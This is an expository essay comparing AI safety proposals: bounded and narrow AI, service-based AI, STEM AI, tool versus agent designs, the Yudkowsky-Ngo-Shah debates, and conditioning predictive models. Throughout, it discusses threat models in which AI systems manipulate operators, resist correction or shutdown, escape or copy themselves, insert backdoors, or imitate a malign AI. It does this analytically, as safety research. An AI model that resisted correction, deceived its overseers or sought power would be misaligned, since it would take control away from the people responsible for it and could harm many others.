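Narrow systems are also easier to check. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, attributes much of their safety to the way people build them, with bounded tasks, defined data, measurable outputs and an established research literature. The developers of a program that reads number plates, for example, can photograph thousands of plates in rain and darkness and count the program's mistakes. Nobody can test a general model this way on everything officers might ask it. The paper recommends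 a narrow tool wherever the data and expertise to build one exist, but accepts that often they will not.

An error rate of this kind is close to what Aguirre means by a guarantee, which is a number for how likely something is to happen and a reason to believe that number. But the error rate applies only to conditions like those in the test. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which advocates language models trained for a single domain, treats their inability to handle anything else as a deliberate safety feature. Its example is a structural engineering model trained on validated physics simulations. The paper predicts that such a model will make fewer confident mistakes on unfamiliar problems. But a network trained only on steel bridges may still return a number for a timber one, and an engineer may believe it.

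*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a possible remedy for agents, training them to recognize situations too unlike those they were trained on and to halt when they meet one. The agent itself must then stop at the edge of its domain, so safety depends on how well it detects that edge.

### Bounded AI

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, develops the idea in more detail. It starts from Adam Shimi's description of alignment as the problem of handling effects on the world of unknown size that nobody can interrupt. If researchers can't make systems with such effects safe, they could build systems whose effects have a known limit and can be stopped.

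Mateusz imagines a space with one dimension for each ability an AI might have. Some combinations of abilities are enough for catastrophe, and some are enough to deliver much of what people want from superintelligence. There may be a "Goldilocks zone" of systems with enough ability to deliver those benefits but not enough to cause catastrophe. A system in this zone would have a spiky profile, very strong in a few abilities and weak in others.

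A simple version has two abilities, chemistry and persuasion, each scored from 0 to 10. Suppose drug research needs at least 7 in chemistry, and catastrophe becomes possible once the two scores add up to 12. A system with 8 in chemistry and 2 in persuasion is in the zone, because it can do the research and its total is only 10. If its persuasion alone rises to 5, the total becomes 13 and it leaves the zone. If a score of 7 in chemistry were enough for catastrophe by itself, there would be no zone.

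Mateusz calls the existence of a usable zone a conjecture. Part of the evidence was that models in early 2025 had uneven abilities. OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly. That gap was an accident of training, and Mateusz does not know how long such gaps will last. The evidence from people is also mixed. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common core of intelligence, but dyslexia and dyscalculia each impair one skill and leave general intelligence intact.

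Bounded AI differs from an older idea that is also called Tool AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky proposed a system that would work out the best action and display it, much as Google Maps displays a route, and leave a person to act. Mateusz summarizes three objections to this. Autonomous agents are often more useful, so people would be tempted to build them anyway. Developers could follow the letter of a vague rule while ignoring its purpose. A sufficiently capable system might also become more like an agent on its own, because agency helps in reaching most goals. Unlike Karnofsky's proposal, Bounded AI allows agents, provided their effects stay inside a chosen domain.

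To judge whether a system meets this standard, Mateusz asks how large its effects could become and whether people could interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain. Bounds outside the domain should be tighter, because operators have less control there. The less certain people are about the bounds, the more they need a reliable way to stop the system. This assumes that people will notice harmful effects before they become unacceptable and will still be able to prevent the worst of them.

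One of the post's examples is an assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them in glassware or on organoids, which are small lumps of tissue grown in a laboratory. Sorted by these questions, its proposed safeguards look roughly like this:

| | How large could the effects become? | Could people stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the domain** | The search favours drugs similar to those already tested, and simulated organs screen the candidates | A person or a non-AI program assesses every experiment beforehand, and trials on animals and humans follow |
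| **Outside the domain** | The assistant lacks the skills to manipulate people or copy itself | Mostly ordinary computer security |

The assistant needs to understand the scientific literature, browse the web, use research tools, turn what it finds into a search through possible molecules, and design and run experiments. It must also correct faults while an experiment is running. It must not be good at modelling human psychology and social dynamics, or know enough computer engineering to replicate itself or escape.

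Parts of the lists are hard to reconcile. Mateusz suggests that training for drug research doesn't need to include politics or society. But medical literature covers addiction, depression and how to persuade patients to take their pills, so an assistant that understands it will learn something about people. Browsing the web also gives the assistant a channel to the outside world, where the safeguards are weakest.

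The forbidden list also leaves out knowledge of poisons, so an assistant could lack every ability on the list and still give a poisoner excellent advice. The list covers the abilities an AI would need to escape or to manipulate its operators, which makes sense if the main worry is the system's own aims.

### Separate services, and a scientist who knows nobody

A developer can also narrow a system's task while leaving its knowledge broad, as with Drexler's translator. Drexler extends this approach to AI as a whole. Companies would build many services, each with a limited purpose, budget and scope of action, and combine them as needed. A car that talks to its passengers would have separate components for vision, planning and speech. No component would need long-term goals of its own, however intelligent it was.

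Drexler's services are less confined than they first appear. He intends them to do, together, everything a single general AI could do, including developing new services. He also doesn't want barriers between their areas of knowledge, since a module that translates chemistry textbooks benefits from training on mathematics. He expects developers to divide up knowledge for efficiency, without trying to restrict what any part can do. Safety therefore comes from the limits on each task and from human control over how the services are combined.

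Drexler acknowledges that the services could help bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent, and that a group of connected services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents.

Hubinger's STEM AI proposal instead limits what the model knows. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to check that it represents nothing else. Because the model would never learn about people, it would be much worse at tricking them. Hubinger also thinks that a model which has to represent agents, such as humans, is more likely to become an agent itself.

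A STEM AI is almost the reverse of the Scientist AI, which explains a written claim partly by its author's motives and so needs to understand people. A STEM AI could not weigh testimony that way, so its developers would have to give it equations, measurements and proofs. Even a physics paper might need editing, because its authors explain whom they disagree with and why.

Hubinger doubts that ignorance of people would be enough to make a model safe. He expects that the best possible STEM model would still develop goals that put it at odds with humans, so developers would have to prevent training from producing such a model. The sandbox could also fail, because a model that considers only technical problems might design another model that considers other things. Hubinger would therefore also require that the model contain either no internal optimizer or only myopic ones, which look no further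 than their current step. He hopes this would be easier to enforce in a model that is ignorant of people.

### Confinement by data, outputs or use

These proposals restrict different things. STEM AI limits the training data, so the model never learns what lies outside its domain. Drexler's translator may have learned about other domains, but it is permitted to output only translations. A hospital's licence for a protein model restricts only how people may use the model. The difference matters most when someone copies or modifies the model.

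If a model lacks an ability because of what its training data left out, a stolen copy will lack it too. Further training may add the ability, but the effort required varies greatly. To make a protein model write fraudulent emails, a thief would have to teach it language from scratch, which is hardly easier than starting with a new model. But a general language model that lacks only virology can already process English and some biology, so a set of papers placed in its prompt might supply much of what is missing.

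Separate software that checks a model's answers, such as the Scientist AI's guardrail, doesn't restrict someone who copies only the model. Mateusz discusses a playful proposal that has this weakness, in which developers train a scientific AI entirely on texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker model then translates its answers into English, but only when they concern medicine. An escaped copy would be less able to manipulate people, and Sumerian text on the internet would look suspicious. But a thief with another translator could read its answers on any subject.

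Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. A copy of the model will refuse them too, until someone retrains it. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove any removable guardrail from a widely available model, and that closed models will also spread unless their security is very strong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Developers cannot safeguard open-weight models against misuse in the same ways as closed models.

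Limits on use, such as contracts, laws and rules about who gets access, apply to people, so a copy of the model doesn't include them. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for harm from systems that combine all three of his properties. Developers of narrow, weak or passive systems could avoid strict liability by making a case that their system is safe. Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools Not AI Replacements*, an interview with Aguirre about a later series of essays, adds limits on access and external guardrails. A determined criminal can easily ignore such rules. But unlike any choice of training data, they can permit a hospital to get a prediction and forbid a poisoner from getting the same one.

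### When the helpful skill is the harmful one

Confining an AI to a narrow domain gives the least protection when the danger lies inside that domain. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk if the abilities that bring great benefits there are hard to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage. Such domains are common, and the post's examples include medical research, psychotherapy, self-driving cars and software for life-critical systems. The promised benefits add to the risk because they encourage people to be too optimistic about safety.

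In toxicology, chemists could use a model that ranks molecules by how poisonous they are to discard the worst ones, but a poisoner could use the same ranking to choose them. Making the model worse at finding poisons would also make it worse at protecting patients. In psychotherapy, the essential skill is understanding how people think and what changes their minds, which the drug assistant must not have.

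The post's software engineer has a similar difficulty. It must be good at programming but unable to deliberately insert a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. Yet a programmer who can recognize and close a backdoor knows most of what it takes to create one. Mateusz also proposes extensive testing and, in high-risk uses, formal guarantees about the code. These safeguards could work even if the engineer can insert backdoors, but then the system is safe because its output is checked, not because it lacks an ability.

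Checks of this kind work better against accidents and hidden aims than against misuse. An outside reviewer can stop the drug assistant from running a dangerous experiment, but only if the person in charge wants a reviewer. Filters can also miss harmful requests. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that some laboratory protocols are used in both harmless and harmful experiments, and that users can break some harmful tasks into steps that each look innocent.

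Aguirre answers by making an exception for virology, where he writes that an expert AI should probably face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of his chapter on tools, also calls for strong restrictions on what developers may release publicly, similar to existing ones on details of nuclear and explosive technologies. This is sensible, but it means that a narrow domain is not enough to make a system safe, and regulators must also consider which domain it is.

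The exception may be hard to enforce with the rest of Aguirre's plan, which caps the computation that goes into an AI at about 10²⁷ operations. He says that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, used a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4. On his estimate for GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or one five-millionth of the cap. The cap would therefore allow valuable medical tools, but it would not stop a small group from training a harmful model of the same size.

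The advocates give up some domains altogether. Mateusz rules out those where the possible damage is large and people understand too little to set reliable bounds, such as automating AI alignment research. Bounded systems could still help with parts of that research that people can oversee or verify. Hubinger excludes alignment work from STEM AI for a different reason. He argues that a model without knowledge of people can't help make other AIs serve them.

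Hubinger worries that a STEM AI might produce technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build but no more likely to be aligned. It could instead work on projects that might help with alignment, such as whole brain emulation, but he is unsure whether that is possible or would help. He sees more promise in a STEM AI's economic value, since advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could pay for safety work on other systems. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that systems this limited could do enough to matter.

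## Safe only if too weak to matter: the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any restriction can leave a system both safe and strong enough to change the world's prospects. Such a system must be able to make plans that work in the real world, and they think this ability is dangerous however its developers intend to use it. The argument goes back to a 2012 exchange between Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky was reviewing Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

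### A tool that displays its plans

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky objected that the institute had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool like Google Maps. Both use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but only the agent carries out that action. The tool shows the user its likely consequences and some alternatives.

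Such a tool has no reason to trick a driver who prefers another route. Karnofsky thought programmers could keep almost any software in this form, because calculating and acting are separate steps in the code. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some. It might help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the institute's earlier research on that problem unnecessary.

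Yudkowsky replied that the calculation is the hard part. Google Maps can search a road network with a standard algorithm, but nobody can list every possible way to cure a disease and score each one. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A machine that improved on their work would have to do original research in computer science and write its own programs, even if its only output was a list of moves.

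Displaying the result is also harder than it sounds. A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move is a search through a vast number of positions. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may not even be able to check that the protein folds as predicted. A developer could tell the oracle to pick whichever explanation gives the user the most accurate beliefs about the plan, but then the oracle would be choosing its words for their effect on the user, which is what Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

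Yudkowsky allowed that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design, but he argued that its builders would face many of the same problems as the builders of an agent. He did not claim that such a tool was bound to fail. Karnofsky later became more worried about AI in general, and listed the risks from advanced AI among the subjects he had changed his mind about (Karnofsky 2016). He had once thought that the difference between tools and agents might explain why so many experts were unconcerned.

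Karnofsky's distinction works well for maps, because a driver can see whether the road is there. It offers less protection when nobody can judge the AI's plan.

### Why large results might need general planning

Yudkowsky developed the argument in 2021 in long written discussions with the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. The discussion with Shah includes Shah's summary of the argument and Yudkowsky's corrections to it.

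The argument starts from the claim that a plan with large effects has to work despite obstacles. Suppose a system draws up a plan to eliminate malaria from a country. Mosquitoes develop resistance to insecticides, a supplier goes bankrupt and a new minister cuts the budget. A list of sensible tips won't solve these problems. The planner has to foresee them, look for ways around them and check that one solution doesn't undo another.

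The obstacles can come from any part of life, so finding such plans takes general reasoning. Yudkowsky thought the language models of 2021 relied on a huge number of shallow patterns, and he doubted that these would ever be enough. He expects that if developers keep selecting systems for more impressive results, they will eventually get one that reasons about consequences in general. Selecting for results does not determine which goals the system will pursue, and most goals are easier to reach with more power and without interruptions.

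Soares uses trading to explain why good plans resemble the pursuit of a goal. Suppose a plan says to trade five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges. Anyone who follows it loses an orange for nothing. A plan whose parts never undo one another like this looks as if it follows from one consistent preference. Consistency does not show what that preference is, so a plan can be very effective at achieving something its users never wanted.

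He also compares a strong plan to a laser that must hit a distant target despite fog and mirrors. The planner has to refocus the beam whenever something scatters it. People who try to shut the system down or give it a new target also scatter the beam, so a planner that is good at overcoming obstacles will tend to overcome these people too, unless its designers find a way to make an exception.

Shah is not convinced that good planning and accepting correction conflict in this way. He points to a design called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI starts out unsure what a person wants and treats the person's behaviour as evidence. This agent has consistent preferences, yet it asks questions and avoids irreversible actions while it is unsure. Yudkowsky answers that the agent will stop accepting correction once it has enough evidence, and that if its assumptions about how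 behaviour reflects wishes are wrong, it will settle on the wrong goal and resist anyone who tries to change it. Shah agrees that nobody knows how to get those assumptions right.

Yudkowsky says all of this happens by default, and he rules out very little in principle. He says engineers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. But he expects developers to build something lethal long before they learn how to make such exceptions.

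### Red cars and blue cars

The argument also depends on the claim that developers cannot restrict general reasoning to one use. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this claim in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if a company trains an AI to be very good at driving red cars, nobody should be surprised when it can also drive blue ones, and that it would be foolish to base a safety plan on the AI being unable to drive blue cars.

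Their main example is a proposal they heard from senior figures in AI to build a highly persuasive system that would talk the world's politicians into banning dangerous AI. Supporters of the proposal considered the system safe because it would only talk. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that to persuade a wary leader, the system would need a detailed model of how people react and would have to search through possible conversations for the few that end in agreement. The same skills would help it persuade its operators to give it more freedom. People can already present good arguments to politicians, so the system would be needed only if those arguments weren't enough, and then it would need a dangerous level of skill.

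Human history partly supports the comparison with cars. Evolution favoured people who could chip stone axes and outwit their rivals, and their descendants used much the same brains to build nuclear power stations. But a car's colour has nothing to do with steering, so the comparison assumes that the two tasks need the same skill. Predicting how a protein folds and predicting how a minister will react have much less in common.

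Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2021 that this matters, when he told Ngo that people might safely design molecular machines with a successor to the protein model AlphaFold if the task posed no new kind of problem beyond protein folding. He doubts that the problems are so similar, but this is a factual question about which tasks share the same skills, and the example of the cars isn't enough to answer it.

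An AI that only writes mathematical proofs is probably the best candidate for a safe and powerful system. People choose a statement, the AI proposes a proof, and a simple, trusted program checks it, so nobody has to read anything persuasive. In 2021 Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a proof of the abc conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. He thought a system that had only learned a huge number of proof patterns might be able to prove it.

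No such aliens exist, so *If Anyone Builds It* asks which theorem would stop the next developer from building something lethal. "I am safe to use" is not a mathematical statement, and anyone who could turn it into one would know enough about intelligence that they could probably design a safe AI directly. Some people suggest a worldwide rule that AIs may only write proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares think this might work, but then the rule would protect everyone and the AI would contribute nothing.

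They call this argument a shell game. When asked about safety, supporters describe an AI that can only write proofs, but when asked about benefits, they imagine an unnamed theorem that would save the world. The charge is fair when a proposal never names its use, although some mathematical results have mattered far outside mathematics. It is less fair to Mateusz, whose drug assistant has a specific task and a list of the abilities it needs.

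### Dangerous plans without an agent

This argument may still apply to the Scientist AI, even though it would have no goals to pursue. In 2021, Ngo suggested a similar system that would work out the best plan for a hypothetical situation without trying to bring anything about. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer. But a user could describe the real world as the hypothetical situation and then follow the plan, without changing anything inside the system. In his discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky said that asking for a system that is both weak enough to be safe and able to save the world is like asking for water that isn't wet.

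The researcher John Wentworth also thinks the danger comes from searching for a plan. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation in which he imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the workable plans involve acquiring resources and power, which help with almost anything. Most ways of getting resources and power would harm people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them all. An oracle that wants nothing could still honestly report a plan from this list.

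Users could inspect each plan before following it, but they would have to recognize the bad ones, and there might be very many. If only one workable plan in a million were acceptable, a team that read 1,000 plans a day would need nearly three years, on average, to find one.

The risk depends largely on how the system looks for plans. A text predictor that continues a document by a cancer researcher favours plans a researcher would write, rather than choosing evenly among all the plans that might work. Those plans are more likely to involve grant applications and mouse studies than seizing power. Wentworth's worry applies more directly to the loop that turns a Scientist AI into an agent by picking whichever plan is most likely to succeed.

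Yudkowsky also addresses text predictors. Researchers' existing plans haven't cured cancer, so a predictor asked for a plan that would do so must write a better one, and its training doesn't limit it to human ability. But he argues that a system able to predict the text of deep, goal-directed reasoning needs the same general abilities as the reasoner. If so, relying on prediction would do little to make the system safe.

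Wentworth's best-known example, *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, describes a danger that requires neither an agent nor a power-seeking plan. Someone asks an imaginary future language model, GPT-N, to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The design works, and the user publishes it. Nobody thought to ask the model whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, though it would have answered yes. By the time people find out, the design has spread too widely to be withdrawn.

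Wentworth compares such a model to a table saw, which is safe only if the operator uses it safely. A saw's dangers are fairly obvious, but people want powerful AI for problems they don't fully understand, so they may not know which questions to ask. He would rather designers built in protection, as in saws that stop when they touch skin. Designers would then have to get this right once, instead of users having to get it right every time. If each use had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a disaster the user overlooked, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent uses would be 63%.

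Commenters on the post disagreed about what the example shows. One saw it as a story about dangerous technology becoming widely available, which could happen even if researchers had solved alignment. Another pointed out that supporters of tool AI never claimed that tools are harmless, only that a tool would not work against its users. People may also become more careful with experience. If the chance of disaster were 1% in the first year and halved every year after, the total chance would stay below 2%.

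Text predictors have a further problem. One comment imagines that 99% of the people who invent such a generator notice the danger and keep quiet, while the other 1% publish their designs. A model that predicts published text would then imitate the inventors who missed the danger.

The commenters are right that the example involves an oversight and then misuse, not a hidden goal. It still shows that a predictor can cause a catastrophe while answering every question honestly. The Scientist AI's guardrail could catch the danger even if the user never asked about bombs, but only if someone had included home-made nuclear weapons among the harms it checks for.

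### Understanding more while pursuing less

Ngo's main reply to Yudkowsky is that understanding the world and pursuing goals in it are different abilities, so an AI could be better than people at understanding and worse at pursuing goals. Humans have both abilities because of how they evolved. They had to survive in a harsh environment and compete with one another for power, while evolution did very little to make them good at science. Genes also pass on hardly any knowledge, so each person has to learn about the world from scratch, which Ngo thinks made humans more inclined to pursue goals.

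A network trained to predict text or answer questions does not face these pressures. In 2021, Ngo cited GPT-3 as evidence. This pretrained language model could do some reasoning, but it showed little sign of pursuing goals and lost coherence in longer tasks. Yudkowsky thought this was because GPT-3 relied on shallow patterns, and he did not expect such systems to become powerful enough to matter without learning to reason more deeply.

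Developers could try to preserve the gap. Ngo suggested training a system on experiments that last hours or days, so that it never learns to keep a project going for months. Yudkowsky warned that a system can handle longer tasks than those it trained on. He recalled a language model, Transformer-XL, that trained on passages of about 380 tokens and could then handle about 4,000.

The two also disagreed about how capable a system can become before the gap closes. Yudkowsky thought that a system of modest general ability, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo found it suspicious that the line should fall between what most people can do and what Einstein could.

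In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo tests the argument by replacing curing cancer with beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis (then an open problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time, but it clearly fails for chess, because chess programs search through moves and evaluate the consequences without trying to seize anything. He accepts the argument for taking over the galaxy, so he asks what determines whether it holds for curing cancer.

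A reply in the same thread suggests that danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the real world. Chess is easy for computers and separate from the real world, whereas building a company is neither. Another commenter adds that a system able to outwit business competitors is not far from realizing that it could outwit other people too. Ngo thinks that this makes sense but that it doesn't explain why danger should begin at that level of difficulty. Danger might begin only with tasks ten times as hard, which would leave room for a lot of useful work.

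Ngo gives good reasons to think that a system with great understanding and little drive is possible. But companies may not keep to this safe design if they have reasons to add more drive. GPT-3 was close to a pure predictor, and developers have since trained the strongest models to act as well as predict. The success of those agents does not show that understanding the world requires goals, since their developers deliberately trained them to complete tasks.

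### Raising the level at which disaster follows

Shah accepts more of Yudkowsky's argument than Ngo does. He agrees that high-impact plans require reasoning about consequences and that developers will eventually build systems capable of it. But he objects that a restriction can be worthwhile even if it would fail against a superintelligence, because many partial measures raise the level of intelligence a system would need to cause extinction.

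For example, if a system can only describe its plans, a disastrous plan has to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't realize where it leads. Producing such a plan takes more intelligence than acting directly. Confining the system to one subject or limiting how far ahead it plans could further raise the intelligence needed to cause a disaster. Shah thinks there is a reasonable chance that such measures would keep systems safe until they are capable enough to help end the danger.

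Yudkowsky answers that these measures make a system less useful as well as less dangerous. He asks why people didn't think of a plan themselves if it is simple enough for them to understand fully. If they can't understand it, their approval offers little protection. He considers a system no more strategically useful than a rock if its plans are too weak to have any large effect in human hands.

But checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A computer may need years to find two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number, while anyone with a calculator can quickly confirm the result. Plans differ in how easily people can check them. An engineer can test a new bridge design in simulations, but nobody can test the long-term effects of an unfamiliar technology on society in advance. Shah's approach is therefore more promising for plans that are easier to check.

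Yudkowsky asked what an AI narrow enough to be safe would do to help with alignment, and Shah gave several examples. One assistant would inspect a neural network, run experiments on it and label its parts in terms people can understand. Another might rewrite the network as readable code. Shah also suggested searching for inputs that make a system behave badly, which developers could use for training or testing. These assistants would need to relate activity in a network to human concepts, but they might not need to be very general or make long-term plans.

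Yudkowsky expected these uses to fall short, though he did not say they were dangerous. He had thought of similar ideas himself. He said better tools might reveal that a system was planning to kill everyone, but give its developers no way to make it stop. He was even less impressed by help with literature reviews, arguing that if it could save the world, people should already be paying humans at least $50 million to do it. Shah replied that searching for bad inputs does more than reveal a problem, because developers can retrain the system on what they find.

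So Shah and Yudkowsky agree that some weak systems are safe, but disagree about how much help people need to align strong ones. Shah also expects AI to improve gradually, as its rules of thumb become less shallow, and he thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change. Gradual progress would give people more time to use safe assistants and learn from early failures. For most of the approaches they discussed, Shah claims only that failure is not overwhelmingly likely.

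### One decisive act or many modest uses

Yudkowsky bases his view of how much help is enough on a forecast he made in 2021. He expected that, even in the best case, only a few groups would have artificial general intelligence for between three months and two years. After that, so many people would have it that someone would destroy the world. The first groups would therefore have to use their systems for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that prevents this. He illustrates the scale with tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, though he says this is not his actual plan. He knows of nothing comparable that humans could do unaided, so he concludes that the act would require superhuman AI.

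Without this forecast, the case that a safe system must be useless is much weaker. A new cancer drug matters a great deal to patients but counts for little by this standard, because it doesn't stop a careless developer. The standard also influences people who are more hopeful about restrictions. A commenter on Mateusz's post about Bounded AI thinks Bounded AI should aim for a pivotal act, even though the post's examples include drug research and software engineering.

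The argument gives a hospital little reason to avoid a narrow system that predicts which molecules bind to a tumour. Yudkowsky readily agreed with Ngo that people have built systems that outperform humans at quite a few tasks but are not general enough even to try to take over the world. He objects that such systems won't protect people from a more dangerous one.

Governments might be able to do that without a decisive act by an AI. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) is an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, the US and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a cautious decade spent on alignment. Modest tools such as Shah's assistants could contribute gradually during such a decade.

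In 2021 Yudkowsky thought monitoring every project closely enough was politically unrealistic, but he and Soares now put more hope in persuading governments. If Anyone Builds It urges AI developers to talk honestly to lawmakers and reports that people in Washington have repeatedly been more receptive than the two men expected. If an agreement can prevent a catastrophe, a theorem prover doesn't need to do so by itself.

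The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the forecast more completely. It compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If that is right, nobody needs a pivotal act, and people can judge restricted systems by how well they do ordinary work.

Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would still hold. Like Drexler's translator, a very capable general model keeps all its other abilities even if a company uses it only for literature reviews, so it is riskier than a system that can do nothing else. The person in the fusion generator example also made a modest request, for a way to power a house.

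Companies also have a commercial reason to make systems more general. If Anyone Builds It contrasts Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with ChatGPT. Deep Blue's victory did not transform the economy, because the machine could only play chess, whereas ChatGPT's breadth led people to expect large economic changes. A company with a safe, narrow predictor can often earn more by broadening it, and if it declines, a competitor may still build a broader system.

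## Safe because of how it is questioned: conditioning a general predictor

If companies are going to build broad predictors anyway, safety may depend on what people ask them. Hubinger and colleagues assume a general predictor that has no goals of its own, and that nobody can read what it knows from its internal workings. They look for questions that would draw out useful answers but not dangerous ones. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, they think well-chosen questions could get slightly superhuman work out of such a system fairly safely.

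### A prompt as evidence

For a pure predictor, a prompt is evidence rather than an instruction. The predictor takes the prompt as the start of a document and infers what kind of world would contain that document and who would have written it. It then gives the most likely continuation. Hubinger and colleagues call this conditioning, as in conditional probability.

The predictor also infers earlier events from later ones. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably in the ground yesterday. A prompt might describe a researcher starting a project, then give the first line of a report written a year later. To continue the report, the predictor has to estimate what the researcher did in between.

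Users control only the predictor's input, not the facts behind it. A prompt can contain a news story reporting that a bank is financially sound, but the predictor may continue it as though the reporter had been fooled. The prediction also depends on the information the predictor already has. If a prompt says that a researcher has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a predictor with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one with a record of his Bay Area childhood might infer that he fled an earthquake.

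Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's output. Hubinger and colleagues gave a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it replied that there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote the opening of a report presented as a full solution, but it offered only generalities. They found it harder to get a serious attempt from the purely pretrained version.

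Dates also cause trouble, because a predictor's training data contains no documents from the future. GPT-3.5 tended to write from the standpoint of its own time even when the prompt gave a later date. If a user asks a predictor for a paper from 2040, the most likely author may be someone writing fiction today. Developers could label every training document with its date and web address, or train the model on text in chronological order so that it always predicts later documents from earlier ones.

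Hubinger and colleagues would use all this to predict people working without help from advanced AI. A modest version would imitate one researcher who is well rested and in a good mood every day. They think researchers work so much better on their best days than on their worst that this would be very useful for designing experiments or criticizing arguments.

### When the likeliest author is a dangerous AI

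Asking for better work can make a dangerous author more likely. Suppose a user asks for a brilliant research paper from 2040. To use invented numbers, say the predictor estimates that 5% of potential authors in 2040 are malign AIs, and that each is 20 times likelier than any other author to write a paper this good. The probability that the author is a malign AI is then

(0.05 × 20) / (0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1) = 1 / 1.95, or about 51%.

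The predictor would imitate a malign AI slightly more often than not, and the paper might contain a subtly flawed design that gives such an AI control. This would happen because the predictor correctly estimated who would write such a paper, not because it had a goal or made an error. But the result depends heavily on the numbers. If malign AIs were only twice as likely to write the paper, the predictor would imitate one about 10% of the time.

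An exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from two leading human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same shift in other kinds of work. When they had GPT-3.5 write a short article about the future of AI and then name its author, it answered "an AI writer". Fine-tuning may have influenced that answer, and an AI author need not be malign, so the experiment supports only the first step of the argument.

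A weak predictor would imitate a superintelligence poorly, which limits the danger from weak models. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust even a person of ordinary ability who is trying hard to act as a malign superintelligence would. The imitation also improves as the predictor does. A future AI might even publish text because it expects earlier predictors to reproduce it.

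Predicting the future is fairly safe if malign AIs are unlikely to exist then, but in that case the world is in less danger to begin with. If they are likely to exist, the predictor is most dangerous just when people most need its help. Conditioning reduces the overall risk only if users can find prompts that make a human author likely even when future malign AIs are likely.

### Making a human author more likely

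A prompt can describe a world with fewer advanced AIs, for example by including news reports that a natural disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. If this cut the share of malign AIs in the invented example from 5% to 0.5%, the predictor's chance of imitating one would fall from 51% to about 9%. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a prompt describing a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. The war is hypothetical, and the user receives only the research that the predicted survivors would write.

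But a malign superintelligence could have faked the news reports. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that such an AI already exists and would fake whatever the prompt contains. If the events in the prompt had a 1 in 100 chance of really happening, the predictor would give about a 9% probability that the reports were fake, rising to about 91% if that chance were 1 in 10,000. Adding reassuring details makes the events less likely to have really happened, so beyond some point it increases the danger.

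Developers could push this limit back by training only on older text, from a time when a hidden superintelligence was less plausible, but the predictor would then lack recent science. They could instead train on everything and ask about an alternative past, but the predictor might treat any conflict with known history as a sign of fiction or tampering.

Another remedy is to remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict an AI author. If the filter missed a few documents, the model could still learn to predict one. A malign AI could also persuade people to write what it wanted, and their writing would pass the filter.

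Users could also divide a large project into many small questions, each modest enough that a human would probably have written the answer. They could not safely paste one answer into the next prompt, because a year's research appearing overnight would suggest that an AI wrote it. The total risk can also grow with the number of questions. If each question had an independent 1% chance of producing a malign author, 200 questions would have an 87% chance of producing at least one. The total would be much lower if the risks were closely correlated, for example because the predictor was already almost certain whether its world contained malign AIs.

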